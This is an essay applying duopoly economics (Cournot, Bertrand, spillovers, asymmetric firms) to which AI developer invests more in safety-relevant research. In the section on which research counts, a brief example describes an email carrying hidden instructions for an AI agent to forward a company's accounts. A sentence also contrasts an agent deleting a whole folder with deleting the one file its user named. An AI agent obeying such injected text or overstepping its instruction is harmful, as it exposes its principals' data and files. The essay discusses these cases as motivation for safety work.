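# Does duopoly theory predict which AI developer invests more in safety-relevant research?

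## What the question asks and what an answer must contain

A duopoly is a market with two sellers, each of whose best choice depends on what the other does. Airbus and Boeing, which sell nearly all the world's large passenger aircraft, are the usual example. Economists like duopoly because it is the smallest market with any rivalry. They have long used it to study research spending, since the value of a firm's research depends on its future sales, which depend on its rival. The question is whether duopoly theory can predict which of two developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) invests more in research that makes those models safer as well as better.

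### Quantities or prices

The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published the first model of a duopoly in 1838. In Cournot competition, rivals choose quantities or capacity, and the market sets the price. For example, two strawberry growers who supply the same market each decide in spring how much to plant, and on market day the price falls until every crate is sold. A grower who brings an extra crate earns the price of that crate but lowers the price of all the others, so both growers hold back a little, and the price stays above the cost of growing the fruit.

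Joseph Bertrand, another French mathematician, later objected that a seller can undercut its rival. In Bertrand competition, rivals choose prices and serve whatever demand follows. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road and drivers regard their fuel as identical. The station that is a cent cheaper gets all the traffic, so the other cuts its price by another cent. If their costs are equal, the undercutting stops only when the price has fallen to the cost of a litre. Most real rivals can keep prices above cost because their products differ, so a small price cut wins over only some customers.

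Products can differ horizontally or vertically. If they differ horizontally, buyers with different tastes choose different products at equal prices, as when some people walk to the café at one end of the street and others to the café at the other end. If they differ vertically, everyone prefers the better product at equal prices, and the weaker one sells only because it is cheaper. AI models differ in both ways. A programmer and a novelist may prefer different models, but neither wants the one that makes up more references.

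A simple linear model keeps the two apart. If firm 1 sells the quantity q₁ and firm 2 sells q₂, firm 1 receives the price

p₁ = a₁ − q₁ − g·q₂

and firm 2's price has the same form with the numbers exchanged. Here a₁ is the most any buyer would pay for firm 1's first unit, and g is substitutability, which runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. A better product has a higher a. Products that suit different tastes have a lower g.

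### Research first, market second

Economists model research as the first stage of a two-stage game. Both firms first choose how much research to do, then compete in quantities or prices with the costs and products that result from their research. Economists solve the game backwards, because the value of a research project depends on how many units the firm will sell afterwards and at what margin. They first work out each firm's profit for every possible pair of research results, then look for a pair of research budgets in which each is the best reply to the other. *Welfare Analysis of Cournot and Bertrand Competition With(out) Investment in R&D* (Tondji, 2016) uses this method for both quantity and price competition.

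People may not reason this way. *Cost-reducing investments* (Schmutzler, 2013) reviews laboratory experiments in which volunteers played the firms. In a Cournot game between identical firms, volunteers who received the finished profit table invested somewhat more than the theory predicts. Those who played the second stage themselves invested less than it predicts, and their outputs hardly responded to the rival's research. The backward solution is best read as a benchmark. It also requires each firm to observe its rival's investment before setting its own price or quantity, a limit that *Competition and investment* (Schmutzler, 2013) acknowledges. AI developers can try out each other's released models, so they probably come close to meeting this condition for investment in abilities that show up in use, but less close for investment in safety.

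The research itself is of two kinds. Cost-reducing research lowers the cost of each unit sold; for an AI developer that could mean answering the same question with less computing. Quality research raises what buyers will pay for each unit. Much of the theory concerns costs while safety work mostly concerns quality, so it matters whether the results carry over. In the linear model they do. Write c₁ for firm 1's unit cost, and its margin on each sale is

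p₁ − c₁ = (a₁ − c₁) − q₁ − g·q₂

Cost and quality enter the model only through the difference A₁ = a₁ − c₁, the firm's net value. If the most any buyer would pay is 15 and a unit costs 5, A₁ is 10. Research that cuts the cost to 4 and research that raises the buyer's maximum price to 16 both raise A₁ to 11, and the firm earns the same either way. Spence (1984) made the point more generally in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance*, arguing that a new product that delivers what customers need more cheaply can have the same ultimate effect as a direct cut in costs.

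The equivalence holds for the firm's profit in this model and should not be extended much further. As Tondji notes, quality research affects buyers directly, while a cost cut affects them only through a larger output. Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and market dominance*, point out that in some models of vertical differentiation a better product need not raise a firm's demand and margin. This applies particularly to the low-quality firm, because improving its product brings it closer to its rival and may start a price war.

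### Which research counts

Safety-relevant capability research is research that makes a model both more useful and less likely to cause harm. OpenAI's work on borderline requests is a well-documented example. Older safety training taught models either to comply or to refuse, which works badly for questions in biology or computer security that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) instead scored each answer from 0 to 1 for safety (s) and for helpfulness (h), and rewarded the model with the product h × s. With invented scores, a very helpful but plainly dangerous answer earns 0.9 × 0 = 0, while a moderately helpful and safe one earns 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The training therefore pushes the model towards the most useful answer that stays within the rules.

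To test the method, OpenAI trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one with the new method, and graded both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts drawn from ChatGPT traffic. The new method made answers to dual-use prompts safer, left safety about the same on the rest, and made the safe answers more helpful. OpenAI wrote the rules, the grading scheme and the model, so the result reflects the company's aims as much as what an outsider would measure. Still, it shows that the same research spending can improve both safety and helpfulness.

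Resistance to manipulation is a second example. Suppose a company lets an AI agent read its email, and a stranger sends a message with hidden instructions to forward the company's accounts. A model that ignores those instructions is safer and worth more to the company. Training a model to resist manipulation can make it somewhat less useful in other ways. In *ReSI* (2026), a study of safety training to make models more resistant, two of the four models tested became more willing to answer harmless requests (one went from 96.0 to 98.8 percent) and two became less willing, by 2.8 points each. All four scored between one and about two points lower on a test of instruction following.

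Instruction following is the third example. An agent that deletes only the file its user named, not the whole folder, is both more useful and less dangerous because it follows the instruction.

This third case also shows how hard it is to separate safety research from ordinary capability research. Some research only raises capability, for example by making a model faster or letting it read longer documents. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how well supposed safety measures can be distinguished from such progress. They combined a dozen capability tests into one score per model and compared it with scores on safety benchmarks. For MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers match human preferences, the correlation with the capability score across chat models was 78.7 percent, close to the 81.5 percent they quote for two American college-entrance mathematics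 tests. They conclude that a developer can raise such a benchmark score simply by training a bigger model, and they would call work safety research only if its results can be separated from general capability.

That rule is reasonable for a research funder, but here it would exclude much of the work that buyers have a reason to pay for, which is where a theory of markets is most useful. The wider definition therefore suits this question better, although it includes some work that a sceptic would call plain product improvement.

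Other research only lowers risks to outsiders. For example, training a model to withhold details about dangerous pathogens protects the public but doesn't benefit the customer, who may find the model slightly worse. Researchers call this kind of loss in capability or convenience a safety tax, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt techniques with a low safety tax. In the linear model, such research leaves *a* unchanged or lowers it. Unless the research saves the developer money some other way, the product market gives neither firm a reason to do it, so there is no ranking of the firms' investment to predict.

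### Three questions that sound alike

Discussions of competition and research conflate three questions: how much research an industry does, how that amount changes when competition gets tougher, and which of two firms does more.

Most of the well-known results answer the second question. For instance, in *Innovation and Competitive Pressure*, Vives (2008) finds that increasing the number of firms tends to lower cost-reducing research per firm, while making their products closer substitutes raises it, as long as average demand does not shrink. These results don't settle how the number of firms affects the industry's total spending. In a made-up example where two firms would spend 5 each and four firms would spend 3 each, the total rises from 10 to 12 even though each firm spends less.

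The total amount of research may reveal nothing about how the firms split it. Schmutzler's review of experiments includes a case from the linear Cournot model in which average research depends only on the firms' average starting cost. Two firms with unit costs of 5 and 5 therefore do as much research in total as two firms with costs of 4 and 6, but only the first pair splits it equally.

A model with identical firms can answer the first two questions but not the third. Swapping the names of two identical firms changes nothing else about the market, so whatever the model implies for one firm it also implies for the other. *Information Games* (2026), which models how language-model firms position their products, contains a formal version of this argument: if the firms are identical and the game has only one equilibrium (a set of choices from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone),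 all firms make the same choice. Differences in capability remove this symmetry and can lead to different choices.

When two firms are identical, the theory can predict that one will do more research than the other, but not which one. Amir, Garcia and Knauff (2010), in *Symmetry-breaking in two-player games via strategic substitutes and diagonal nonconcavity*, describe classes of games between identical players in which every equilibrium without randomisation is unequal. One of their examples is research followed by market competition. Hefti (2017), in *Equilibria in symmetric games*, explains that unequal equilibria come in mirror-image pairs. If it is an equilibrium for firm 1 to do 5 units of research and firm 2 to do 2, it is also an equilibrium for firm 1 to do 2 and firm 2 to do 5.

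Hefti also shows that identical firms must do the same amount of research if each always cuts its own research by less than its rival's increase. The example does not meet this condition, because a firm's best reply falls from 5 to 2 as its rival's research rises from 2 to 5, a drop of one unit for each unit the rival adds.

Any prediction about who invests more rests on a stated difference between the firms. Athey and Schmutzler make this explicit with an assumption they call exchangeability, which means that firm 1 would earn exactly what firm 2 earns if it were in firm 2's situation. The firms differ only in their starting positions, such as one having lower costs or a better product. A founder's sincere concern about safety affects the prediction only if it changes something in the model, such as what buyers will pay.

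An answer must also specify what "more" means. The models usually compare the size of the improvement each firm achieves. If both firms face the same research costs, the one with the larger improvement has also spent more money. But Schmutzler raises the possibility that the firm ahead has used up the easy gains, in which case it may spend more than its rival and improve less. Research as a share of revenue is a third measure, and a small developer can easily lead on it while spending less in total.

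### Where the benefit of a safer model lands

A safer model can benefit, first, the buyers who notice the improvement. They pay more for it, which raises a, so the safety research works like any other quality research. The verified share, v, is the fraction of a true safety improvement that buyers recognise and pay for. It may well be low, because safety is close to what economists call a credence quality, one that buyers cannot judge even after using the product. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the difficulty is that safety research has to show what nobody can make a system do, whereas ordinary AI research demonstrates what a system can do.

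Some of the benefit stays with the developer, which has fewer accidents to repair and fewer claims to settle. This own-harm share, L, does not depend on customers being able to judge safety, because the developer bears these costs directly. The rest goes to third parties who pay nothing for it, such as people who would have been defrauded with the help of a less careful model. Customers who are safer without knowing it have the same effect on the developer's profit as these third parties, because they do not pay extra for safety they do not notice.

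In an invented example, an improvement prevents harm worth 1 per unit sold. Buyers recognise half of it and the developer saves a tenth in costs, so v is 0.5 and L is 0.1. Net value rises by 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 does not affect how much research the developer chooses. An improvement can even increase harm to third parties. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that some techniques for making AI systems follow their users' intentions also increase the risk that malicious users will use those systems dangerously. Two developers with equal net value and equal research costs may still differ in v or in L, and either difference is enough to break the tie.

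## How Cournot and Bertrand competition affect research spending

The simplest case has two identical firms, and it shows how much research the market gives a developer reason to do before differences between developers are considered. In the symmetric solution, both firms do the same amount of research. That amount depends on whether they compete in quantities or prices, how similar their products are, and how much of each firm's research its rival can copy. All the worked examples below use invented numbers.

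### Sales and profits

Under Cournot competition, firm 1 chooses q₁ and takes q₂ as given. Its margin on each unit is A₁ − q₁ − g·q₂, so its profit is

(A₁ − q₁ − g·q₂)·q₁

Selling one more unit earns the margin but lowers the price of every other unit. The two effects cancel when A₁ − 2q₁ − g·q₂ = 0, so firm 1's best quantity is (A₁ − g·q₂)/2. Firm 2's best quantity has the same form, and solving the two equations together gives

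q₁ = (2A₁ − g·A₂) / (4 − g²)

At that quantity, firm 1's margin equals q₁, so its profit is q₁². If both firms have a net value of 10 and g is 0.5, each sells 4 units at a margin of 4 and earns 16.

Under Bertrand competition, firm 1 chooses its price and takes its rival's price as given. Write m₁ for its margin, p₁ − c₁. Turning the two price equations around shows how much it sells:

q₁ = [(A₁ − m₁) − g·(A₂ − m₂)] / (1 − g²)

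Profit is m₁·q₁, and the margin that maximises it is (A₁ − g·A₂ + g·m₂)/2. Combining this with firm 2's best margin gives

m₁ = [(2 − g²)·A₁ − g·A₂] / (4 − g²)

Firm 1 then sells m₁/(1 − g²) units and earns m₁²/(1 − g²). With the same numbers as before, each firm sells 4.44 units at a margin of 3.33 and earns 14.8. Prices and profits are lower than under Cournot competition because each firm expects its rival to hold its price fixed, so a price cut seems likely to win some of the rival's customers. Under Cournot competition, a price cut is less attractive because each firm expects its rival to keep selling the same quantity.

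Both solutions depend only on A, so a cost cut and an equal rise in quality are equivalent under either kind of competition, although the cost cut and the quality rise lead to different prices. In the Cournot example with *a* at 15 and a unit cost of 5, each firm charges 9. If firm 1 cuts its cost to 4, it sells 4.53 units at a price of 8.53 and earns 20.6. If it instead improves its product so that *a* rises to 16, it sells the same number of units at 9.53 and earns the same amount.

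### How much research each firm does

In the research stage, raising net value by x costs k·x²/2, so each further step costs more than the last. With k equal to 2, an improvement of 1 costs 1 and an improvement of 3 costs 9.

Under Cournot competition, a small rise in A₁ raises firm 1's profit at the rate 4q₁/(4 − g²). The firm keeps doing research until this return has fallen to the cost of the next small step, k·x. When both firms improve by x, each has a net value of A + x and sells (A + x)/(2 + g) units. The condition becomes

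4(A + x) / [(4 − g²)(2 + g)] = k·x

In the example this is 0.427 × (10 + x) = 2x, so each firm chooses an x of about 2.71.

The return under Bertrand competition is 2(2 − g²)·q₁/(4 − g²), and each firm sells (A + x)/[(1 + g)(2 − g)] units. This gives

2(2 − g²)(A + x) / [(4 − g²)(1 + g)(2 − g)] = k·x

or 0.415 × (10 + x) = 2x, and each firm chooses an x of about 2.62. In money, that is 6.85 per firm, compared with 7.35 under Cournot competition.

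Two effects work in opposite directions. The first, the output effect, should lead the Bertrand firm to do more research, because a firm that sells more units gains more from an improvement worth 1 per unit. Before any research, the Bertrand firm sells 4.44 units and the Cournot firm sells 4.

The second is the strategic effect, which comes from the rival's response. Under Cournot competition, a firm with a better or cheaper product sells more, and its rival responds by cutting output. That raises the first firm's price and adds to its gain. Under Bertrand competition, the rival responds by lowering its price, which reduces the first firm's gain. In the linear model, the size of the strategic effect is a fraction g²/(4 − g²) of the output effect in both cases, but it is positive under Cournot and negative under Bertrand. At g = 0.5 the fraction is 6.7 percent. The first small step of research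 therefore returns 4 × 1.067 = 4.27 per unit of improvement under Cournot and 4.44 × 0.933 = 4.15 under Bertrand.

Firms do more research under Cournot than under Bertrand competition at every g between 0 and 1. Clearing the fractions from the two conditions leaves 8 + 4g − 4g² for Cournot and the same expression minus 2g³ for Bertrand. Since g³ is tiny when g is small, the kind of competition hardly affects research unless the products are fairly close substitutes. But at g = 0.9, each firm chooses a research level of 2.76 under Cournot and only 2.17 under Bertrand.

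The last of those numbers, 2.17, comes from an unstable equilibrium. At g = 0.9 and k = 2, if one Bertrand firm does slightly more research than that, its rival's best reply is to cut back by about twice as much, which gives the first firm reason to do even more. In another equilibrium of the same example, one firm improves by 5.56 and the other does no research. Buccella, Fanti and Gori, in *The R&D investment decision game with product differentiation*, stress that results for the symmetric equilibrium are meaningful only if it is stable in this sense, which requires research to be expensive enough. When products are very similar and research is cheap, price competition may split two identical firms into a leader and a follower.

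Otherwise identical firms can also differ in whether they set a quantity or a price. Semenov and Tondji (2019) proved in *On the Dynamic Analysis of Cournot-Bertrand Equilibria* that when one firm does each, the quantity-setter invests more in cost-reducing research. The output effect explains this in the linear example, where the quantity-setter sells 4.6 units before any research and the price-setter sells 3.8.

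### Why published results disagree

Qiu (1997), in *On the dynamic efficiency of Bertrand and Cournot equilibria*, found that when two firms with differentiated products both do cost-reducing research, they do more of it under Cournot competition, as in the symmetric example. Prices are still lower under Bertrand competition. Spillovers do not change the ranking of research, but Cournot competition can be better for society when spillovers are strong, research is productive and products are close substitutes.

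*Comparing Cournot and Bertrand Equilibria in a Differentiated Duopoly with Product R&D* (Symeonidis, 2003) analyses research that improves quality, which is more relevant to AI safety than research that cuts costs. In its model, higher quality makes buyers want more units at any given price but does not raise the highest price anyone would pay, so the result does not simply repeat the linear model's equivalence between cost and quality. Cournot firms still spend more on research than Bertrand firms, and the ranking also holds with a second form of demand and a second way of modelling spillovers. Buyers pay higher prices under Cournot competition, but when spillovers are strong and products are similar, the gain in quality can still leave them better off.

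AI developers do both kinds of research at once when they work on cheaper computing and better answers. Lin and Saggi showed in 2002 that the ranking becomes ambiguous for such firms, according to Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove (2008) in *Dynamic efficiency of Cournot and Bertrand competition with cooperative R&D*.

Older work reaches the opposite conclusion. According to *Modeling the intensity of competition* (Bonanno, 2026), Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a cost-reducing invention is worth more to a firm in a perfectly competitive industry than to a monopolist. In the linear model, a monopolist with a net value of 10 sells 5 units and earns 25. If it cuts its unit cost by 3, it sells 6.5 units and earns 42.25, a gain of 17.25. A firm in a competitive industry starts with no profit. If it alone can use the invention, it can charge just under its rivals' cost, supply all 10 units that buyers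 want at that price, and earn 30. The monopolist gains less because it was already making a profit and because it restricts its output.

Delbono and Denicolò extended this reasoning to oligopoly in 1990. In their model, firms that sell identical products race for a patent, and they do more research under Bertrand competition than under Cournot. If the patent raises the winner's net value from 10 to 13, the winner earns 30 under Bertrand competition and the loser earns nothing. Under Cournot competition the winner earns 28.4 and the loser still earns 5.4, so winning adds only 23. Delbono and Denicolò also found that Bertrand firms spend more on the race than is good for society.

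*The Incentives for Cost Reduction in a Differentiated Industry* (Bester and Petrakis, 1991) models a firm that can cut its cost by a fixed amount while its rival's cost stays the same. The firm gains more from the cut under Cournot competition when the two firms' products are poor substitutes, and more under Bertrand competition when they are close substitutes.

This seems to contradict Qiu. Symeonidis attributes the difference to Bester and Petrakis's assumption that only one firm can invest. We can check this explanation with the shared example. Suppose both firms start with a net value of 10 and one raises its value by 3. The table shows the increase in that firm's profit, before the cost of research, when the rival stays at 10 and when the rival has already moved to 13.

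| Substitutability | Rival's net value | Gain under Cournot | Gain under Bertrand |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 | stays at 10 | 15.4 | 15.1 |
| g = 0.5 | already 13 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| g = 0.9 | stays at 10 | 16.5 | 17.3 |
| g = 0.9 | already 13 | 13.3 | 7.3 |

Bertrand competition encourages more research than Cournot competition only when the products are very similar and the rival doesn't improve its own. Then the improved product takes nearly the whole market. Its sales rise from 4.8 to 10.7 units, while the rival's fall to 0.3. Under Cournot competition, its sales rise only from 3.4 to 5.3. If the rival has already improved its product, a firm that improves its own only catches up, and under Bertrand competition two firms with similar products of equal quality earn little.

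The smaller the improvement, the closer substitutes the products must be before Bertrand competition gives a stronger incentive than Cournot. It follows from Bester and Petrakis's proof that, when the firms start level, the ranking switches at g = A/(A + half the improvement). With A = 10, the switch is at 0.87 for an improvement of 3 and at 0.98 for an improvement of 0.5. Because the symmetric solution is built from small improvements by both firms, it always favours Cournot.

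The gains in the table also determine how many firms invest. Suppose that at g = 0.9 the improvement is a single project that costs 10. Under Cournot competition both firms invest, since even the second to do so gains 13.3. Under Bertrand competition only one invests, because the second would gain just 7.3. If the project costs 17, neither firm invests under Cournot competition and one does under Bertrand competition. When products are similar, Bertrand competition can thus give a firm more reason than Cournot competition to invest ahead of its rival, but less reason to match a rival that has already invested.

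Uncertainty about whether research will succeed has a similar effect. Mukherjee (2005), in *Competition, innovation and welfare*, studied two firms with identical products, each of which may succeed or fail independently. If success raises a firm's net value from 3 to 6, a firm that succeeds alone drives its rival out and earns 9 under either kind of competition. Under Bertrand competition, both firms earn nothing if both succeed or both fail. Under Cournot competition, each earns 4 if both succeed and 1 if both fail. When the rival fails, success therefore adds 9 to a firm's profit under Bertrand and 8 under Cournot. When the rival succeeds, it adds nothing under Bertrand and 4 under Cournot. The Cournot firm has the stronger incentive once the rival's chance of success exceeds 20 percent. Mukherjee (2003), in *Bertrand and Cournot competitions in a dynamic game*, had found the same pattern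 with differentiated products.

Which models fit safety-relevant research depends largely on how the work proceeds. Qiu's and Symeonidis's models resemble the case where reliability improves a little with every model release at both developers, while the models of Arrow and of Bester and Petrakis resemble the case where only one developer can use a breakthrough.

### Tougher competition and the inverted U

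Moving from Cournot to Bertrand competition lowers prices, so economists often treat it as a move to tougher competition. But it also changes how rivals respond to each other. Bonanno tried to isolate the effect of toughness by having firms set prices throughout and varying the weight each puts on its rival's profit. A weight of 1 amounts to collusion, a weight of 0 is ordinary Bertrand competition, and with a weight of −1 each firm maximises the difference between its own profit and its rival's. Prices fall as the weight falls. In Bonanno's example, the benefit of a small cost cut, per unit of cost saved, also rises from 9 to 11.2 and then to 13.5. Bonanno concludes that tougher competition strengthens the incentive to innovate.

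That conclusion depends on including the rival's weighted profit in the benefit. If only the investing firm's own profit is counted in the same example, the benefit falls instead, from 13.5 to 11.2 to 10.1. The example therefore supports Arrow's view only for firms that want to beat their rivals as well as make money.

Substitutability is another measure of how tough competition is. Vives's finding on closer substitutes assumes that the total market does not shrink, and a larger market by itself raises research per firm. This condition matters in the linear model because, at given prices, buyers want fewer units in total when g is higher. In the Cournot example with k = 2, each firm's improvement falls from 3.33 for unrelated products to 2.67 at g = 0.67, then rises to 2.86 for identical products. Under Bertrand competition, it falls from 3.33 to 2.17 at g = 0.9.

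The best-known evidence on how tougher competition affects innovation comes from British industry. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) counted patents from 311 firms listed in London between 1973 and 1994, giving more weight to patents that later ones cited. They measured competition in each of 17 industries by how thin profit margins were. Patenting followed an inverted U, rising with competition up to around the level of the median industry and then falling.

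Innovation can change how much competition an industry has, so Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition that came from government policy, such as privatisations and the European single market. They still found an inverted U between competition and patenting. They also found one when they used research spending instead of patents, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant. The evidence for an inverted U is therefore weaker for research spending than for patents.

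Their explanation is a duopoly model in which each industry has two firms that are either level or one step apart. Tougher competition reduces the profits of level firms, so they try harder to get ahead, which Aghion and colleagues call the escape-competition effect. Tougher competition also gives a firm that is behind less reason to catch up, because it would earn little once level. They call this the Schumpeterian effect, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought market power encouraged innovation. Where competition is weak, the firms in most industries are level, so the escape-competition effect dominates. As competition gets tougher, more industries have one firm ahead, and the Schumpeterian effect comes to dominate.

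In an example with invented numbers, a leader's profit is 0.5, and the firm behind copies the leader at a rate of 0.3 even if it does no research. As competition goes from its weakest to its toughest, the innovation rate of a firm level with its rival rises from 0.47 to 0.74, while that of a firm behind falls from 0.38 to 0.24. These two effects nearly cancel, so the industry's overall rate changes little, rising from 0.785 to a peak of 0.804 and then falling to 0.790.

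In this model the firm ahead does no research because Aghion and colleagues assume it can never extend its lead. Whenever the leader takes another step, the follower automatically copies the previous one. The inverted U describes how much innovation an industry produces, and one cannot use it to predict whether a leading AI developer will spend more than its rival.

The table below sets the main results side by side.

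| Source | What it assumes | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | One firm gets a cost-reducing invention that others cannot use | Worth more to a firm in a competitive industry than to a monopolist |
| Delbono and Denicolò | Identical products, patent race | More research under Bertrand |
| Bester and Petrakis | Differentiated products, one firm can make a fixed cost cut | Stronger incentive under Cournot for poor substitutes, under Bertrand for very close ones |
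| Qiu | Differentiated products, both firms do cost-reducing research, with spillovers | More research under Cournot |
| Symeonidis | Differentiated products, both firms do quality research, with spillovers | More research under Cournot |
| Lin and Saggi | Both firms do cost-reducing and quality research | Ranking ambiguous |
| Mukherjee | Identical products, research may fail | More under Bertrand if success is unlikely, under Cournot if it is likely |
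| Vives | Many market structures, identical firms | More firms tend to lower research per firm; closer substitutes raise it if the total market does not shrink |
| Aghion and colleagues | British industries, 1973–1994; duopolies with level or unequal firms | Innovation rises with competition, then falls |

### When research leaks to the rival

So far each firm has kept the results of its own research. In practice rivals read papers, hire each other's staff and study each other's products. The standard model of such spillovers comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two Cournot firms sell identical products, and when one lowers its unit cost by x, the other's cost falls by β·x without payment. The number β runs from 0, when nothing leaks, to 1, when everything does. In the notation used here, firm 1 sells

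q₁ = [A + (2 − β)·x₁ + (2β − 1)·x₂] / 3

The term 2 − β shrinks as more leaks out, so the private return falls. If nothing leaks, an improvement of 1 raises firm 1's sales by two thirds of a unit. If everything leaks, firm 1's costs still fall by the full amount, but its rival's costs fall equally. The rival then expands too, and firm 1's sales rise by only one third of a unit.

The other term, 2β − 1, represents the effect of the rival's research on firm 1. Firm 1 loses when β is below 0.5, because the rival's lower cost takes away more sales than the leaked knowledge brings in, and gains when β is above 0.5. A firm that decides alone ignores this effect on the other firm. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin compared this with joint research, in which the two firms choose their research to maximise combined profit but still compete for customers. The firms then take the effect into account, so they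 spend more than they would alone when β is above 0.5 and less when it is below.

With differentiated products the term becomes 2β − g, so the threshold falls to g/2. Products that overlap less take fewer sales from each other, and a smaller leak is enough to make one firm's research good news for the other. With A = 10, g = 0.5 and k = 2, the threshold is 0.25:

| Spillover β | Each firm's improvement, separate research | Each firm's improvement, joint research |
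|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.71 | 1.90 |
| 0.25 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.59 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 8.89 |

Products can be better even when firms do less research. In the last row, separate firms each contribute an improvement of only 2.35, but each also receives the other's, so net value rises by 4.7, compared with 2.71 without leakage.

The leak must be larger under Bertrand competition than under Cournot competition for joint research to exceed separate research. In the linear model, the Bertrand threshold is g/(2 − g²), which is 0.29 at g = 0.5 and 0.76 at g = 0.9. The corresponding Cournot thresholds are 0.25 and 0.45. Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove attribute the difference to pricing, because a leak that lowers the rival's cost also leads it to cut its price, which hurts both firms.

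An agreement to do research jointly can therefore be an agreement to do less of it. Firms have the strongest motive to agree to do less research when their products are identical. With g = 1, k = 2 and no leakage, two Cournot firms would each earn 11.1 if neither did any research. But each has a reason to invest whatever the other does, so both invest and each earns 10.2 after paying for the research. Buccella and colleagues identify this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off, and show that product differentiation can remove it. At g = 0.5, the same research raises each firm's profit from 16 to 18.5.

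D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also considered firms that cooperate on research and collude on output. When spillovers are large, these firms do even more research than firms that cooperate on research alone, because they keep more of its value, but they sell less. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin originally claimed that full collusion also brought research closest to the social optimum when spillovers were small. They corrected this in an erratum (1990). When β is 0.4 or less, research is closest to the social optimum if the two firms compete in both research and output.

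According to the erratum, β is higher for general research done before any product exists than for work on a specific application. It is also higher when products are standardised, because results spread more easily between them. Firms that can choose β have reason to keep it low. Buccella and colleagues report that in the basic model each firm prefers to keep its results secret, even though both would earn more if they shared them.

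The spillover rate β probably varies widely across safety-relevant research. A general training method spills over easily once a developer publishes it, as OpenAI did with its scheme for rewarding answers that are both safe and helpful. Rivals still have to do the engineering, but they don't have to pay for the idea. Fixes for the particular ways one company's agent misreads instructions spill over much less. The private return on published methods is lower, and joint research is more likely to raise spending on them. Two developers that planned their research together might well do less work on product-specific fixes.

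## The case that the larger developer invests more

The output effect is the main reason to expect the larger developer to do more safety-relevant research. Making a model safer costs a developer roughly the same however many people use it, but the benefit grows with use. Once a developer has trained a model to ignore hidden instructions in emails, every copy ignores them. If this improvement earns a hundredth of a cent per request, a developer whose customers send a million requests a month gains $100 a month, and one whose customers send a billion gains $100,000. The argument assumes that both developers face the same research costs and that a given improvement earns both the same amount per request.

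### Two unequal firms

Under Cournot competition, firm 1's profit is q₁², and q₁ rises at the rate 2/(4 − g²) as the firm's net value rises. A small rise in net value therefore increases its profit at the rate 4q₁/(4 − g²). The expression for firm 2 is the same, with q₂ in place of q₁, so if one firm sells twice as much as the other, the same small improvement adds twice as much to its profit.

To see how much research follows, take an invented pair of firms with A₁ = 12 and A₂ = 8, and keep g = 0.5 and k = 2. Firm 1 is the leader, meaning the firm ahead in net value, and firm 2 is the follower. Before any research the leader sells 5.33 units and the follower 2.67, so the first small step returns 5.69 to the leader and 2.84 to the follower. Each firm continues until its return equals the cost of the next step, 2x, which gives

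x₁ = 0.533 × [2(12 + x₁) − 0.5(8 + x₂)] / 3.75

x₂ = 0.533 × [2(8 + x₂) − 0.5(12 + x₁)] / 3.75

In the solution, the leader does 3.82 units of research and the follower 1.61, which widens the gap in net value from 4 to 6.2. The leader spends 14.6 on research and the follower 2.6. Compared with the case where neither firm does any research, the leader's profit after research spending rises from 28.4 to 36.6, while the follower's falls from 7.1 to 6.5.

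Subtracting the second condition from the first gives a more general result:

x₁ − x₂ = θ × (A₁ − A₂ + x₁ − x₂), where θ = 4 / [k(4 − g²)(2 − g)]

Here θ is 0.356. As long as θ is below 1 and both firms do some research, the leader does more, however small its initial advantage. If the firms start close together and research is so cheap that θ exceeds 1, there can be several equilibria, including one where the follower does most of the research.

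The two firms together improve by 5.42, exactly as much as two equal firms with a net value of 10, but they spend 17.1 instead of 14.7 because the leader takes the later, more expensive steps. *Standing on the Shoulders of Midgets* describes the same two forces in a model with a dominant firm and a smaller rival. Dominance makes an improvement worth more to the big firm and discourages the small one, which the paper calls the "shadow of Google" effect.

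Under Bertrand competition the leader chooses 3.81 and the follower 1.43, so the gap in net value grows to 6.4. The table shows the results for products that are more alike or less alike.

| Substitutability | Cournot: leader | Cournot: follower | Bertrand: leader | Bertrand: follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 4.00 | 2.67 |
| g = 0.5 | 3.82 | 1.61 | 3.81 | 1.43 |
| g = 0.7 | 4.24 | 1.11 | 4.68 | 0.15 |

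When g = 0, the firms do not compete, and the larger one still improves 1.5 times as much as the smaller. The larger firm therefore improves more with or without rivalry, but rivalry makes the gap much wider.

Cournot competition led to more research when the firms were equal, but when they are unequal and g = 0.7, the leader does more research under Bertrand competition. This is because price competition moves sales towards the better firm, which Zanchettin (2003), in *Differentiated duopoly with asymmetric costs*, calls the selection effect. In the notation of the linear model, Zanchettin's results imply that the follower sells nothing under Bertrand competition once A₂/A₁ falls to g/(2 − g²), and nothing under Cournot competition once it falls to g/2. With net values of 12 and 8, the follower sells nothing under Bertrand competition once g reaches 0.85, but under Cournot competition it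 still sells something even if the products are identical.

Zanchettin also finds that the better firm can earn more under price (Bertrand) competition than under quantity (Cournot) competition, contrary to the usual result for substitutes. With identical products, the leader in the example supplies 8 units at a margin of 4 and earns 32 under Bertrand, compared with 28.4 under Cournot. The model has no research stage, but we can use its solution to estimate the value of research. For the leader, a small improvement returns 8 per unit of improvement under Bertrand and 7.1 under Cournot, while for the follower it returns nothing under Bertrand and 1.8 under Cournot. So if two AI developers compete mainly on price and customers see little difference between their products, the case that the larger one invests more is especially strong.

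### Whether the lead keeps growing

Athey and Schmutzler distinguish weak increasing dominance, in which the leader invests more than the follower, from strong increasing dominance, in which the leader's market share also grows.

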